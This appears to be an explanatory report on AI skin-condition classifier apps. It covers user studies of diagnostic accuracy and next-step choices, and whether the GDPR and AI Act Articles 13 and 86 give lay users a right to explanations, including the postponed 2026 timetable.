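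The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One used its usual tools, such as web search. Another used a prototype app that offered three to seven possible conditions with textbook images and details of symptoms and treatments. The third used the same screen, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists, to imitate an AI that is always right.

People named the condition correctly in 8 per cent of cases with their usual tools, 23 per cent with the AI's list and 36 per cent with the dermatologists' list. Part of the AI's advantage over their usual tools came from people guessing more often, in 62 per cent of cases instead of 41 per cent. When they guessed, they were right about 20 per cent of the time with their usual tools and 37 per cent with the AI. They also gave a wrong name in more cases overall, with the share rising from about 33 to 39 per cent.

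Even when the list matched the dermatologists' diagnoses, nearly two thirds of answers were wrong or missing, and a better classifier could not have prevented those failures. People had to compare the case with the textbook images. Summarizing such research, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that people tend to anchor on the example images an app shows.

Naming a condition also did little to help people with the most important decision, which was what to do next. With their usual tools, people chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment, in 60 per cent of cases. The AI's list did not significantly improve this figure, and the dermatologists' list raised it only to 63.5 per cent. People who used the AI were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have, at 30 per cent compared with 27 per cent.

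Dermatologists had written the prototype's explanation of each skin condition without reference to the particular case. The text therefore did not explain how the classifier had reached its suggestion, and neither did GPT-4V's text in the mole experiment.

Because the study had a control group, it is good evidence of how the whole tool compares with ordinary searching. It doesn't separate the effects of the names, images and text, and no group saw a heatmap. The mole experiment described earlier varied only what appeared beside the label, so it is better evidence on that point.

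### What observing users cannot show

Studies of people with real skin concerns are closer to everyday use but often lack a comparison group. In *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI*, 110 people used an app on their own conditions and then saw a clinician. Sayres and Liu report that the share who correctly named their condition rose by 260 per cent, though from a low level, and that clinicians called the app helpful 92 per cent of the time. Everybody used the app, so some of the improvement might have come from spending more time on the problem or from seeing any list of conditions. The clinicians' approval doesn't show that patients made better decisions.

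*Towards Better Health Conversations* cites research on insurance records in which use of a skin cancer app was associated with more claims for skin malignancies. The app may have led people to have cancers treated earlier, or to have growths treated that would never have harmed them. People who download such an app may also already be more worried about their skin. Even a perfectly matched comparison with non-users would measure the effect of the whole app, not of its explanations.

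### The GDPR and the meaning of "intelligible"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whoever controls their data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Legal scholars long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses that phrase only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble.

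The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let people understand which of their data the system used, and how.

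The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also held that a company can't withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The case was about credit data, so applying it to images is an inference. A Grad-CAM heatmap alone would probably fall short, since it marks places in a photograph without giving any principle that connects them to the label. A paragraph that a language model wrote from the photograph and the label would be easier to understand, but it would describe the mole and not the procedure "actually applied". The Court seems to call for faithfulness with that phrase, although it set no technical test for it. The closest match to the Court's own example would be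 to run the classifier again on a photograph without the ink and report the result in a sentence such as "Without the ink, the result would have been 'nevus'."

The woman with the phone probably can't demand any of this, because the app gives her a label and she decides what to do about it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it heavily. By analogy, the label might count if a clinic automatically turned away everyone whose mole the app labelled harmless. She could argue that a missed melanoma affects her far more than losing a phone contract, but it is uncertain whether a court would call the label a decision when only she acts on it. She can still request a copy of her photograph and the result the company stored under the general right of access in Article 15.

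### Article 13 of the AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, an EU law from 2024, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

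Under the current device rules, software that supplies information for a diagnosis normally needs an outside assessment. An app that labels moles "melanoma" is therefore very likely high-risk through Annex I. An app that its maker intends only to provide general information might not count as a medical device. Sayres and Liu, for example, write that their prototype was not meant to be diagnostic.

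Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. If the maker of a skin classifier knows that surgical ink causes false alarms, a warning about this belongs in the instructions. Information about features that help explain the output is required only "where applicable".

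A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A clinic that checks patients' moles with the app is a deployer, but the woman using it at home is not, so Article 13 does not entitle her to an explanation. The medical device rules help her more, because they already require makers of devices for lay people to provide information that such people can easily understand and apply. That information covers how to use the device, not why it gave a particular result.

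Neither a heatmap nor a generated paragraph would satisfy Article 13 on its own, because neither contains the required facts about accuracy and limitations. A provider might comply without offering either if the clinic could interpret the label properly with the help of the instructions.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't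 already provide it.

Article 86 does not cover an ordinary medical app, because the app is high-risk under Annex I, not Annex III. The woman's case also lacks a deployer who made a decision about her. Article 86 could apply if somebody used the same classifier for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance, sorting emergency patients by urgency, or deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for healthcare services. Some systems fall under both annexes, which the amended Act explicitly provides for.

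Suppose an insurer raised the woman's premium because of the melanoma label. Neither a heatmap of her mole nor a paragraph about its asymmetry and border would satisfy Article 86, since neither shows what part the label played in setting the premium or what else counted. A paragraph could be enough if it instead explained that the label had moved her into a higher price band, that an employee had reviewed the case, and which other facts had mattered. Article 86 does not expressly require an account of how the classifier arrived at "melanoma", though someone could argue that a meaningful explanation has to include one.

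Commentators sometimes overstate the Act's provisions. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, but Article 86 is not on the list. National penalties may still apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says those fines apply to violations of the Article 86 right. The guide correctly notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated ones.

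### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 13 and 86 unchanged. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Does it help the woman with the app? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
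| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Data controller to the person concerned | Probably not, unless someone else bases a decision on the label | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Not directly, since she isn't a deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | No, unless someone uses the system for an Annex III purpose | 2 August 2026 |

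Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III moved to the later dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, these provisions would leave almost nobody able to use Article 86 before December 2027. One could argue, though, that Article 86 can be used sooner, because it refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

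The same transitional rule affects skin apps. If the woman's app is lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 and its design does not change significantly, Article 13 will not apply to it after that date either. Apps change often, and it isn't obvious whether retraining a classifier on new photographs would count as a significant change.

Article 13 may apply to medical devices only in part, or not at all. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it can limit where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the European Commission's separate *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adds them through device law.

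According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, negotiators on the 2026 amendment rejected that move in May, but it remained possible under the separate reform. In September 2026, the German association of TÜV testing companies was still warning that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).
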